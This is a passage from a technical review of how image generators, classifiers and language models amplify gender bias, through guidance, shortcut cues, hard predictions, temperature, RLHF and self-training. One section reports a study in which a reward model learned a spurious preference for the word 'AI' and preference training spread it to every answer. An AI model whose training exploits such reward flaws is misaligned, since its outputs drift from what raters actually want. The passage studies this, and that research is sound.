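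Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, likewise kept their trained models fixed and changed only the generation settings. They trained some models on digits with coloured backgrounds, and others on faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. Stronger guidance strengthened the association between digit and background colour, and between age and gender. High guidance made the output more biased than the training data, but with low guidance and few steps it could be less biased.

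One of their digit experiments shows that guidance doesn't always favour the majority. Each digit had its own usual background colour, which appeared in 90% of its training pictures. For the digit 9 this was grey, which is also close to the average of all the colours. Under strong guidance, grey backgrounds disappeared from the generated 9s, because guidance pushed the pictures away from the average.

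The number of noise-removal steps also affected the share of men in the images. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and generally rose with the number of steps. At the highest share, there were about three quarters fewer women than at the lowest. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. Roos and colleagues had no matched figure for lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that the setting changes the bias, but not whether the output was more biased than the data.

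They suggest that using few steps causes numerical errors, which can move the output towards less common pictures. Many samplers also add fresh noise during generation, and they think this noise is more likely to move a picture towards the common type than away from it. In their digit models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added noise. In Stable Diffusion it mattered even without added noise, so the noise can't explain the lawyer result.

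### Male and female majorities

Several studies have found that image generators exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. Kim and colleagues tested whether guidance contributes to this by comparing pictures generated at a low and a high guidance scale. They wrote four prompts for each of 25 occupations, 13 with a male majority in the American workforce and 12 with a female majority.

| | SD 3 | FLUX.2 |
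|---|---|---|
| Male-majority prompts amplified | 75.0% | 96.2% |
| Female-majority prompts amplified | 70.8% | 39.6% |
| Average rise where amplified, male majority | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average rise where amplified, female majority | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

The asymmetry is very clear for FLUX.2. For SD 3, the proportions of amplified prompts are almost the same, and the difference is mainly in the size of the rise.

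The idealised formula predicts such a pattern if the models draw mostly women when given an empty prompt. Kim and colleagues estimated the balance point, where guidance leaves the share of women unchanged, at 61% women for SD 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. Below that point, guidance tends to reduce the share of women, even in jobs where they are a slight majority. When the researchers changed the empty prompt to lean towards "male", the balance points fell to 52% and 50%. The difference between the upward and downward shifts shrank from 3.8 to 0.3 points for SD 3, and from 8.2 to 4.7 for FLUX.2.

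The asymmetry shrank when the researchers changed the empty prompt, which is good evidence that the empty prompt causes part of it. It is unclear why the empty prompt produces mostly women. The developers haven't published the training data for either model, but Kim and colleagues suspect that an attempt to balance the genders during training may have had this side effect.

The same explanation, that the empty prompt leans female, doesn't work for SD 1.5. Its balance point lies on the male side, so guidance should tend to favour women in evenly mixed occupations. Yet *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that 77% of SD 1.5's pictures showed men at a guidance scale of 7.5, so most of the surplus of men must have another cause.

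### Correcting the guidance

Kim and colleagues turned the adjustment of the empty prompt into a general correction, called StayFair. The generator represents each text as a list of numbers, $E$. The correction moves the numbers for the empty prompt along the direction from "female" to "male":

$$E(\text{adjusted})=E(\text{empty})+\alpha\,\frac{E(\text{male})-E(\text{female})}{\|E(\text{male})-E(\text{female})\|}$$

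A positive $\alpha$ makes the empty prompt more male. Because the program subtracts the empty-prompt estimate, guidance then favours women. A negative $\alpha$ does the reverse. For each prompt, the method searches for the $\alpha$ that gives about the same share of women at the lowest and highest guidance scales. It doesn't change the user's prompt or retrain the model.

The researchers tested this on 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With FLUX.2, the share of women in an average occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points across the scales before the correction and by 8.4 points after it. Measures of picture quality and of how well the pictures matched their prompts hardly changed.

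The correction keeps the share of women steadier but doesn't make it equal to men's. For the average occupation, FLUX.2's largest deviation from an even split fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points, and at 36 points one gender still appears in about 86% of the pictures. Searching for the right $\alpha$ also takes many test pictures. A quicker version that estimates $\alpha$ from ten pictures achieved about two thirds of the improvement on new prompts with SD 3.

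Guidance can also undo other corrections. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of SD 1.5 that earlier methods had adjusted to draw women and men more equally at a guidance scale of 7.5. The balance shifted when the scale changed. In the version with retrained weights, the share of women varied by 19.3 points across the five scales. Training it at randomly chosen scales reduced this variation to 12.0 points but increased the average bias. Adding StayFair instead reduced the variation to 9.4 points and slightly reduced the average bias.

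### Data, wording and settings

Much of the link between occupation and gender in a generator's pictures comes from its training data. Girrbach and colleagues used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate pictures for thousands of occupations and other social categories. For each category, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in LAION-400M pictures whose captions contained the category's name. A straight-line fit between the two shares explained 63 to 64% of the variation between categories.

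Like a correlation, that figure measures how close the fit is, not how large the bias is, so it doesn't show that the data cause 64% of the bias and the model adds the other 36%. Some of the unexplained variation could also come from the mismatch between prompts and captions, since the comparison included captions that state the person's gender. Both versions were trained on subsets of a larger LAION collection, so the comparison used only a close substitute for their real training data.

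The effect of guidance also depends on the prompt's wording, which may explain why Seshadri and colleagues found so little amplification when they used captions as prompts. Suppose 70 detailed captions describe people whom the model would always draw as men, and 30 describe people whom it would always draw as women. Guidance can't make these outcomes any more likely, so the batch stays at 70% men. But a single vague prompt that gives 70% men without guidance could give 93% with it. If this explanation is right, guidance amplifies bias mainly when the prompt leaves gender open, as audit prompts deliberately do.

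Small changes in a prompt's wording could then have large effects. Kim and colleagues found that two neutral prompts for the same occupation sometimes fell on opposite sides of the balance point, so guidance pushed the images from one towards women and the images from the other towards men.

None of these studies varied guidance while comparing the pictures with closely matched training captions, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 4.35 points for SD 1.4 comes from guidance and how much from other sources. Another possible source is CLIP's text encoder, which turns prompts into numbers for Stable Diffusion and was trained on a separate dataset that CLIP's developer has not released.

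## Controlled experiments: when classifiers amplify and when they do not

Classifiers, the programs that choose a label for a picture, have no guidance setting, so something else must cause the amplification in the cooking study. To find out what, researchers need to change one thing at a time, which is hardly possible with photographs of people.

### Why researchers use an artificial group

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) trained classifiers to tell whether an MS-COCO picture showed someone labelled as a woman or as a man, with different parts of the picture hidden. Each classifier was scored on random pairs of pictures, one of a woman and one of a man, by how often it rated the woman's picture as more likely to show a woman. Guessing gives 50%.

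| What the program had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A list of the labelled objects in it | 75.4% |
| The picture with a box covering the person | 70.8% |
| The person's pose, scaled to a standard size | 58.0% |
| The picture's average colour | 58.0% |

Average colour probably helps because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. People labelled female fill 18% of the picture on average, and people labelled male fill 13%. If a model misses more skateboards in pictures of women, the cause could be the women, the framing or the missing grass. Removing the differences does not solve the problem either. Meister and colleagues examined a method designed to erase gender from pictures and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed lay outside the person.

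### Pictures with inverted colours

Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a group that has nothing to do with what a picture shows. Their 2022 study was the first systematic experiment on when classifiers amplify bias. They used three standard collections of tiny pictures: Fashion MNIST, which shows clothes in greyscale, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals, vehicles and other things in colour. They called a random half of the categories "positive" and the rest "negative", and trained a network to tell the two apart. They repeated most experiments with 20 random splits and averaged the results, so that the findings wouldn't depend on a single split.

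To create the groups, they inverted the colours of some pictures, as in a photographic negative. Networks can easily detect this. In a preliminary test, one recognised inversion in 100% of Fashion MNIST pictures and 96% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the skew. The researchers inverted each positive picture with probability $1/2-\epsilon$ and each negative one with probability $1/2+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$ the colours are unrelated to the label, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ they determine it. At $\epsilon=0.3$, 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones are inverted, so about 80% of the pictures with ordinary colours are positive.

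The researchers measured amplification with the gender-to-task version of the directional measure, using inversion in place of gender. Three hypothetical networks illustrate the measure at $\epsilon=0.3$.

| Network | Ordinary pictures labelled positive | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 80% | 0 |
| Looks only at whether the colours are inverted | 100% | +20 points |
| Ignores inversion and mislabels 10% of each class | 74% | −6 points |

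The direction depends on what the network relies on when it is wrong.

### Skew, model size and amount of data

With no skew, the networks showed no amplification, but this result is not very informative because the measure needs an existing association to amplify, as Bell and Sagun (2022) point out in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. At the other extreme, a complete skew can't grow. Between these extremes, the networks consistently amplified the bias. On Fashion MNIST, the effect grew until the skew was nearly complete. On CIFAR-100, it peaked at a lower skew, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ the networks dampened the bias, probably because they sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted.

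The effect of model size was less predictable. Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers from 8 to 110 and the width of the first layer from 4 to 64 channels. They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small, which limits how complicated a pattern it can learn. In all three tests, amplification was high for the most limited networks, lowest for those in between, and higher again for the most flexible ones.

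The researchers suspect that amplification has different causes in very limited and very flexible networks. A very limited network can learn only easy features, such as inversion. A very flexible one can learn both the object and the inversion, and can use the inversion to make its predictions more confident, which lowers the training penalty. The researchers didn't test either explanation directly.

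Accuracy peaked at a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would miss the second value. Finding it requires knowing which group each picture belongs to, and with gender, developers often lack that information or prefer not to collect it.

The researchers trained networks on amounts of data ranging from a tenth of CIFAR-100 to all of it, keeping the number of training steps the same. With more data, accuracy rose steadily, while bias amplification first rose and then fell. The researchers think that networks with very little data memorise quirks of their few pictures and never learn the general skew, so they have nothing to amplify.

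Overconfidence did not reliably predict amplification. A model is overconfident if, for example, it is right only 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. As overconfidence rose, amplification increased among the larger networks but decreased among the smaller ones.

### Changing which cue is easier

The clearest clue to the cause of amplification came from measuring it during training. Hall and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-100 at $\epsilon=0.3$ and tracked amplification throughout the 500 passes through the data. It was very strong early on and then fell as accuracy improved, apart from small rises whenever the researchers lowered the learning rate.

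The networks almost immediately became accurate on pictures that fit the pattern (positive with ordinary colours, negative with inverted colours). They were very inaccurate on the exceptions at first and improved on them slowly. Early in training, they behaved much like the hypothetical network that looks only at inversion. Classifying by inversion alone is quick to learn and right 80% of the time, but to get the other 20% right a network has to recognise what is in the picture.

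If this account is correct, making the label easier to recognise than the group should reverse the early effect. To test this, the researchers swapped the two, training new networks to detect whether a picture was inverted and using the object's category as the group. They kept the type of network and the strength of the skew the same. The new networks dampened the bias early in training, and the dampening largely disappeared later as they began to use the object as well. So the strength of the skew alone can't determine whether a network amplifies it.

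A second manipulation changed the difficulty gradually. The researchers blended two CIFAR-10 pictures, one that determined the label and one that determined the group:

$$I=\eta\,I_{\text{group}}+(1-\eta)\,I_{\text{class}}$$

For example, the label might depend on a picture of an aeroplane, with a bird laid over it to mark the group. At $\eta=0.2$ the aeroplane dominates, and at $\eta=0.8$ the bird does. Because $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are separate, the researchers could change how visible each picture was without changing the skew. The networks dampened the bias when the group picture was faint. Amplification began to rise once the group picture was more visible than the class picture, and became positive at higher values of $\eta$.

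These experiments support the hypothesis that a model relies on whichever cue is easier to detect, and that it amplifies a bias mainly when group membership is easier to recognise than the class it has to predict.

However, the blended pictures don't show that networks rely on the easy cue more than they should. At $\eta=1$ the aeroplane is invisible, so the most accurate strategy is to go by the bird every time. That would amplify the bias by 20 points at $\epsilon=0.3$, even without any special preference for easy cues.

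### More than an ideal guesser would

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested for such a preference in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by comparing networks with the best possible classifier. They generated their own data, so they could calculate exactly how much this classifier would rely on each cue.

Each example was a list of 100 numbers containing two cues to the right answer. The main cue was right 90% of the time, and the other, the shortcut, was never more reliable than that. The researchers then multiplied the shortcut's signal. This makes the shortcut easier for a network to pick up but adds no information, so an ideal classifier would rely on it no more than before. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger signal. They also relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the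 signal strength. This over-reliance was greater in deeper networks and hardly appeared in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

The same happened with photographs of birds in front of land or water. As the background matched the type of bird more reliably in training, a network's accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Accuracy on these pictures improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out its colour.

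These experiments measured how much networks rely on a cue, not whether their labels were more skewed than the training data. But they support the step in the argument that the blended pictures left unresolved.

It is hard to predict which cue a network will learn more easily. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of how readily a network picks up a cue, and reports that it rises when the cue is more strongly correlated with the right answer. A stronger skew can therefore make a cue both more useful and easier to learn. When there are several shortcuts, however, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than the others. This is a serious limitation for photographs of people, which contain many cues to gender.

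### What this could mean for the cooking photographs

In the cooking case, the model has to predict gender and can use the activity or setting as a cue. A kitchen may be easier to recognise than the gender of a cook who is seen from behind or visible only as a pair of hands over a pan. If so, the hypothesis predicts that the model will rely on the kitchen and label too many of the cooks as women. When someone's gender is obvious but their handbag is small, the hypothesis predicts that the model will instead rely on gender to decide whether there is a handbag.

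This is an inference from pictures with inverted colours, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare how hard gender and setting were to recognise. Wang and Russakovsky's masking experiment fits it, since covering the people increased the influence of objects on predicted gender. But the original imSitu model predicted the right activity only about a third of the time, so activities were not easy to recognise. The model may still have detected a kitchen when it predicted the wrong activity.

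### Tests on faces and occupations

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) came closer to the question of gender in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*. They trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "male". For each trait, they compared the share of men among the people the network classified as having it with the share among those who had it according to the correct labels. They took gender from the labels in both cases, so only the network's mistakes about the trait could make the two shares differ.

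Amplification was highest for double chins (5.3 points), wavy hair (4.7) and pointy noses (4.5). The researchers noticed that the networks were inaccurate and uncertain about the most amplified traits, and that some, such as pointy noses, seemed hard even for people to judge. The hypothesis predicts this when gender is easier to see than the trait. It isn't a clean test, because the people who labelled the noses may also have been influenced by gender.

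Training a separate network for each trait increased amplification. For "oval face", amplification was 15 points with a dedicated network and 4 points with a single network that learned all 40 labels, although the dedicated networks were more accurate.

Iofinova and colleagues also examined pruning, which shrinks a network by setting most of its internal numbers to zero. Networks with up to about 90% of these numbers set to zero amplified bias little more than full networks did, but amplification rose clearly beyond 95%. This resembles the left side of the V found with inverted pictures, except that the pruned networks were as accurate as the full ones.

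Their results also count against overconfidence as the main cause. The network with 99.5% of its weights removed amplified bias more than the full network, even though it was much better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.013 compared with 0.054. Its predictions were also less certain. The share with a probability between 10% and 90% roughly doubled, and hard predictions turn each of these into a yes or no.

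Both kinds of network also gave the less common answer too rarely. When the researchers adjusted each trait's cut-off so that the network reported the trait about as often as it occurred, most of the amplification disappeared in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. This correction didn't use gender.

In a further test, the researchers added an artificial cue to pictures of faces, either turning them grey or inserting a small yellow square. For "blond" and "smiling", they added the cue to 95% of the training pictures that had the trait and 5% of those that didn't. The networks' amplification scores rose sharply. But the test pictures had no such skew, so a network that carried over only part of the training skew would still score above zero. The result therefore doesn't show amplification beyond the training data.

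The same difficulty affects *Biased Attention*, by Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023). They collected pictures of chief executives, engineers, nurses and schoolteachers, and trained networks on either equal numbers of women and men or a nine-to-one split that followed gender stereotypes. They tested all 80 networks on balanced pictures. The skewed training lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in convolutional networks, the older type, and 17 in vision transformers.

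Mandal and colleagues conclude that transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do. But the loss of accuracy on balanced pictures shows only that the networks rely on gender, because a network that merely reproduced the nine-to-one split would also do badly on them. The transformers also seem to have learned the task poorly. The published figures imply that, even after balanced training, they were right only 42 to 48% of the time, against 54 to 74% for the convolutional networks. Guessing among the four occupations would give 25%. The difference may come from training transformers on only a few thousand pictures.

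### Unequal accuracy without any skew

Bell and Sagun studied balanced data in which one group is harder to classify. They combined an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They compared the accuracy gap when one network learned both tasks with the gap when each task had its own network.

Learning both together multiplied the gap by 1.19 for ResNet-18, a common image network, and by 0.84 for LeNet, a much older and simpler one. LeNet may have narrowed the gap only because it did badly on both tasks. The widening peaked early in training, as amplification did with the inverted pictures. But the gap grew less in wider networks, and weight decay had almost no effect, so the V shape did not appear here.

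Unequal accuracy and amplification may still share a cause, because in both cases the network learns the easy part first. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (*When majority rules, minority loses*, 2025) and Subramonian and colleagues have since analysed related effects mathematically.

### Models with earlier training

The networks in the inverted-picture study started from random numbers. Developers now usually start from a model already trained on a large general collection, then train it further on their own task. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that a bias from the first stage is most likely to survive when the correlation is strong, when the second stage has few pictures, or when the biased cue stands out more than the real one. The last condition closely matches the relative-difficulty hypothesis. The bias was fairly easy to reduce. On CelebA, a modest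 change to the mix of pictures in the second stage cut it almost in half without hurting performance.

Cabello and colleagues trained vision-language models to answer questions about pictures, then measured amplification in questions about people. All the models dampened the gender bias. The researchers took gender from the wording of the question, so the models could read it directly, while the answer often required a close look at the picture. If being easy to recognise were enough for a group's bias to be amplified, these models should have amplified it. The researchers trained most models only once, and scores often varied between runs, but the direction was the same for all the models.

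They also gave the models extra general training on captions with neutral words, such as "person" in place of "woman". In one family of models, this brought amplification closer to zero when the models filled in hidden gendered words. It had no consistent effect on amplification after the models learned their final tasks.

### From small pictures to current models

The inverted pictures show, as photographs of people couldn't, that networks can amplify a skew when no label is a guess, the two groups are equally large, and group membership has no real connection with the answer.

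Gender differs on each of these points. Men outnumber women by more than two to one in MS-COCO, annotators sometimes infer gender from the scene, and some labels, such as "moustache", have a real connection to gender. Inversion also changes every part of a picture, whereas the visible signs of gender may be a few blurred pixels. It is therefore unclear how often gender is the easier cue in ordinary photographs.

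The labels were also much simpler than those in most real systems. The network chose between only two classes, so every picture it misclassified went to the other class, while a model that chooses among hundreds of activities can spread its mistakes over many labels. The pictures were at most 32 pixels wide, too small to show most of the details that reveal a person's gender or what they are holding.

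No one has yet run an equivalent experiment on chatbots or image generators. Biderman and colleagues point out that no study follows an imbalance in the data through every stage of training to the finished model, and that each stage of a language model's training could amplify, preserve or dampen it. Researchers have released families of language models with copies saved throughout training, which would make such a study possible, but researchers studying gender bias have not yet used them.

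## Theory: what follows from choosing the most likely answer

A model can amplify a bias even if it doesn't favor easy cues. If it must give one answer per picture and always gives the likelier one, it will choose the majority gender whenever it can't determine the person's gender, so its answers will overrepresent that gender.

### Pictures that give no clue

Suppose a share $p$ of the cooks in a collection are women, and a share $u$ of the pictures give no usable evidence of gender, such as a pair of hands over a pan. Suppose also that women make up the same share of the cooks in clear and unclear pictures. The model labels the clear pictures correctly and, if $p$ is above one half, answers "woman" for every unclear one. The share of cooks it labels as women is

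$$(1-u)\,p+u=p+u(1-p)$$

so the amplification is $u(1-p)$. With $p=0.67$, a value of about 0.52 for $u$ gives the 84% that Zhao and colleagues reported. Out of 100 cooks, 48 would then appear in clear pictures (32 women and 16 men) and 52 in unclear ones (35 women and 17 men). The model labels 32 + 52 = 84 of them as women, and the 17 extra "women" are all men.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured $u$, and one could match any figure from 67% to 100% by choosing a suitable $u$. To test the explanation, researchers could black out everything except the person, ask several people to judge each cook's gender, and count the pictures on which they do no better than chance. Researchers could also check whether the model labels about 52% of the male cooks as women and hardly any of the female cooks as men, as it should if the explanation is right.

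A model scored on accuracy should always choose the most likely answer. On the unclear pictures, always answering "woman" is right 67% of the time. Sampling answers in proportion to the odds is right only when the random answer matches the person, which happens $0.67^2+0.33^2$, or about 56%, of the time. Over all 100 cooks, the model gets about 83 right if it always picks the likelier answer and 77 if it samples.

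This model's probabilities are accurate. It gives "woman" a probability of 67% on the unclear pictures, and "woman" is correct for 67% of them. Its probabilities for "woman" also average 67% over the whole collection, the same as in the training data. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore amplify a bias, but only when a program turns its probabilities into hard predictions.

### Partial evidence

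Real pictures aren't simply clear or unclear. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what the most accurate possible classifier does when the evidence for each of two classes follows a bell curve and the curves overlap. If $D$ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, the amplification is

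$$1-p-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right),\qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table applies this formula to gender. The column headings give the strength of the evidence, measured by how often the best classifier would be right if women and men were equally common.

| Women in the data | Right 84% of the time | Right 69% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
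|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 55% | 0.8 | 3.9 | 11.0 |
| 67% | 2.7 | 11.6 | 25.8 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Weaker evidence about gender always increases the amplification. More skew in the training data increases it only up to a point, because a share of 90% can't rise by more than 10 points. For a share of 67% to become 84%, the evidence would have to be so weak that the best classifier would be right only about 65% of the time on equal numbers of women and men.

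Leino and colleagues checked the formula on four ordinary data sets. In one about diabetes, 66% of the people belong to the larger class. The formula gives an amplification of about 9 points, and a simple trained classifier over-predicted that class by 8 points. The researchers also point out that removing this kind of amplification always reduces accuracy, because the classifier is already the most accurate possible.

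### How well the predictions hold up

The findings on skew fit the version in which pictures give partial evidence. In the cooking study, amplification was stronger for the more skewed activities. In the experiments with inverted colours, it rose with the skew and, on CIFAR-100, fell again near the extreme. The simpler version, in which pictures are either clear or unclear, fits less well. It predicts the largest amplification just above an even split, where the minority share is largest and can shrink the most. It would also need 70% of the pictures of serving and every picture of tuning to be unclear, though the result for tuning may be a fluke, since only about six of its held-out pictures would have shown women.

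Amplification seems to be greater when the evidence is weaker. When Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in training pictures, objects had more influence on the predicted gender. In the face experiments, amplification was high for traits the networks were uncertain about, such as pointy noses.

Chance could explain why some activities moved away from their majority, even though the formula never gives a negative result. Each activity's score has a standard error of about 6 to 9 points. If every activity had a true amplification of 5 points, chance alone would make 20% to 30% of them appear to move the other way. That agrees well with the researchers' slides, which list 70% of verbs and objects as amplified, but not with the published paper's figure of 45.75% of verbs, which already looked like a mistake.

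Ovens in MS-COCO are harder to explain. Most of the people pictured with them were men, so choosing the likelier answer should have raised men's share, but it was lower in the model's labels. The model uses the whole scene, and other things in a kitchen may be more strongly associated with women than the oven is. The skew of a single object therefore isn't always enough to predict which gender's share will rise.

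If choosing the most likely answer caused all the amplification, a model's probabilities would show none. On imSitu, however, Jia and colleagues found 3.2 points of amplification in the probabilities and 9.7 in the hard predictions, so the step from one to the other added 6.5 points. After their correction had removed nearly all the amplification from the probabilities, 6.7 points remained in the hard predictions. Both comparisons suggest that choosing the most likely answer causes roughly two thirds of the amplification on this task. Something in training must have caused the rest.

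### Temperature

A language model that samples its words can still favour the likelier answer, because most systems have a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.7, a probability of 67% for "she" becomes 73%. At 0.5 it becomes 80%, and at 0.2 it becomes 97%. Near zero, the program almost always chooses the most likely word. For a choice between two words, lowering the temperature has the same mathematical form as guidance in an image generator that gives evenly balanced results for an empty prompt.

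Lowering the temperature favours the most likely single word, so it doesn't always favour the more common gender. Suppose a model starts a story by choosing a name. "Elena" has a probability of 20%, four other women's names have 5% each, and six men's names have 10% each. Men's names make up 60% of the total, but at a very low temperature the model almost always chooses "Elena".

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) measured the effect in OLMo 3 by asking it for stories about people in 15 occupations, without stating a gender, at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. The results imply that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 multiplied the odds of a female character by about 2.6. In most of these occupations, the model's characters were already more often female than American workers are, so the lower temperature increased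 an existing skew toward women.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier OLMo with its training text for 220 occupations. It reports that changing the prompts and sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.7, had little practical effect on the share of women, explaining under 3% of the variation. This is consistent with the formula, in which a temperature of 0.7 would move an occupation from 75% men to 83%. If the share of women typically varies by 20 points between occupations, an 8-point shift in one of the four settings would explain only about 3% of the variation.

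Their other finding fits the theory less well. The average occupation was 25 percentage points from an even gender split in the training text and 35 points from it in the output of the base model, the version before any later training. The amplification appeared under every setting, including plain sampling at a temperature of 1, where a model that matched its training text should show none. Part of it may come from how the researchers counted. In the training text they counted gendered words in sentences, but in the output they kept only responses that mentioned a single gender, which can exaggerate an imbalance. For example, if each response mentioned two people whose genders were unrelated, and 75% of all such people were men, 90% of the responses that mentioned a single gender would be about men.

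### Training on human preferences

Chatbots usually go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then raises the scores that the reward model gives the chatbot's answers. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version.

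*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives what this training does, at its best, to two competing answers A and B. If a share $s$ of the raters prefer A,

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the usual small values of $\beta$, the exponent is 10 or even 100. Suppose a model writes "he" and "she" equally often in a certain kind of story, and 55% of raters prefer the version with "he". With an exponent of 10, the new model writes "he" 88% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer "he", it does so 98% of the time.

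This can happen even if raters have no view about gender. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points to evidence that people tend to favour answers to which the model already gave a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If the reward for an answer includes $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its old probability, training raises that probability to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, and 67% becomes 80%. A temperature of 0.5 has exactly the same effect, except that the user can turn the temperature back up.

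A model that starts out strongly favouring one answer may stop giving the rarer one altogether. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes this in models that initially favour one answer by 99 to 1, and attributes it to the penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough on its own to make a model settle on a few answers. But further training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can leave a model too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the data.

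These results concern the range of a model's answers. The evidence on gender is more complicated. In the earlier OLMo, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 35 points to 21 with training on example conversations, then rose to 25 with preference training. By then the model over-represented women in most occupations. Thaler and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the preference data were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8%, compared with 20.4%). The preferences may therefore have counteracted the original skew.

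Gadhia and colleagues found a similar shift in OLMo 3. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example conversations, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. The uncertainty ranges for these three stages overlap so much that only the increase over the base model is well established. Even that increase may be partly due to the prompts, since the base model completed an unfinished text while the later versions received an instruction. In the example conversations, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and the occupations appeared mostly with men, so these counts don't explain the shift. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women.

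Which gender benefits may depend on the reward model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models on sentences from Winogender and found no shared direction of gender bias, although the models' training data partly overlapped.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed how preference training can amplify a bias that no rater wants. They trained a language model to give two kinds of answer, good ones that contained the word "AI" and poor ones that didn't. Another model, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. A ranking doesn't record why one answer was better, so the reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word as well as the quality. Preference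 training then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, which they defined as claiming that one gender is superior. For these, they generated up to 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, which amplified all nine biases. This happened even with reward models that didn't favor the word "AI", because the biased answers really were better. When the researchers made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias stopped growing.

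The same thing could happen with gender if a model wrote livelier stories about men, perhaps because it had learned from more such stories. Raters who chose the livelier stories would then also be choosing stories about men. This is only a possibility, because Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their models, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

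### Training on a model's own output

Some of what models write and label ends up on the web, and developers may collect it as training data for the next model. *How AI Fails Women*, a policy report (Gender Equity Policy Institute, 2026), lists this feedback as one of four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people. Experiments show that feedback can strengthen a bias, but not that it always will.

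Taori and Hashimoto analysed a data set that grows in rounds. In each round, people label $m$ new examples, the current model labels $k$ more, and the researchers train a new model on everything collected so far. If no model's output is more biased than its training data by more than $\delta$, and this error doesn't grow as the data set does, the total amplification can never exceed

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

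The limit is $2\delta$ when the model labels half of the new examples and $5\delta$ when it labels 80% of them. It holds for any number of rounds, because new human labels keep pulling the data back toward the original proportions. A model that samples faithfully has a small $\delta$, so it stays close to those proportions.

They then ran this process on imSitu, using activities in which women made up 60 to 80% of the people, with an average of 70%. The first model already predicted 90% women. With $\delta$ at 20 points, the limits were 40 and 100 points, but the share could rise by only 30, so the limits gave no protection. After 16 rounds, the models predicted 95% women when half of the new labels came from the model, and 97% when 80% did. Activities with mostly men shifted further towards men.

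Hard predictions alone can't explain the later rise. If an ideal model labels every unclear picture "woman", adding those labels to the data only makes "woman" more likely for such pictures, so the next ideal model gives the same answers. The share of pictures labeled "woman" should jump once and then stay constant. The climb from 90% to 97% must therefore come from imperfect learning.

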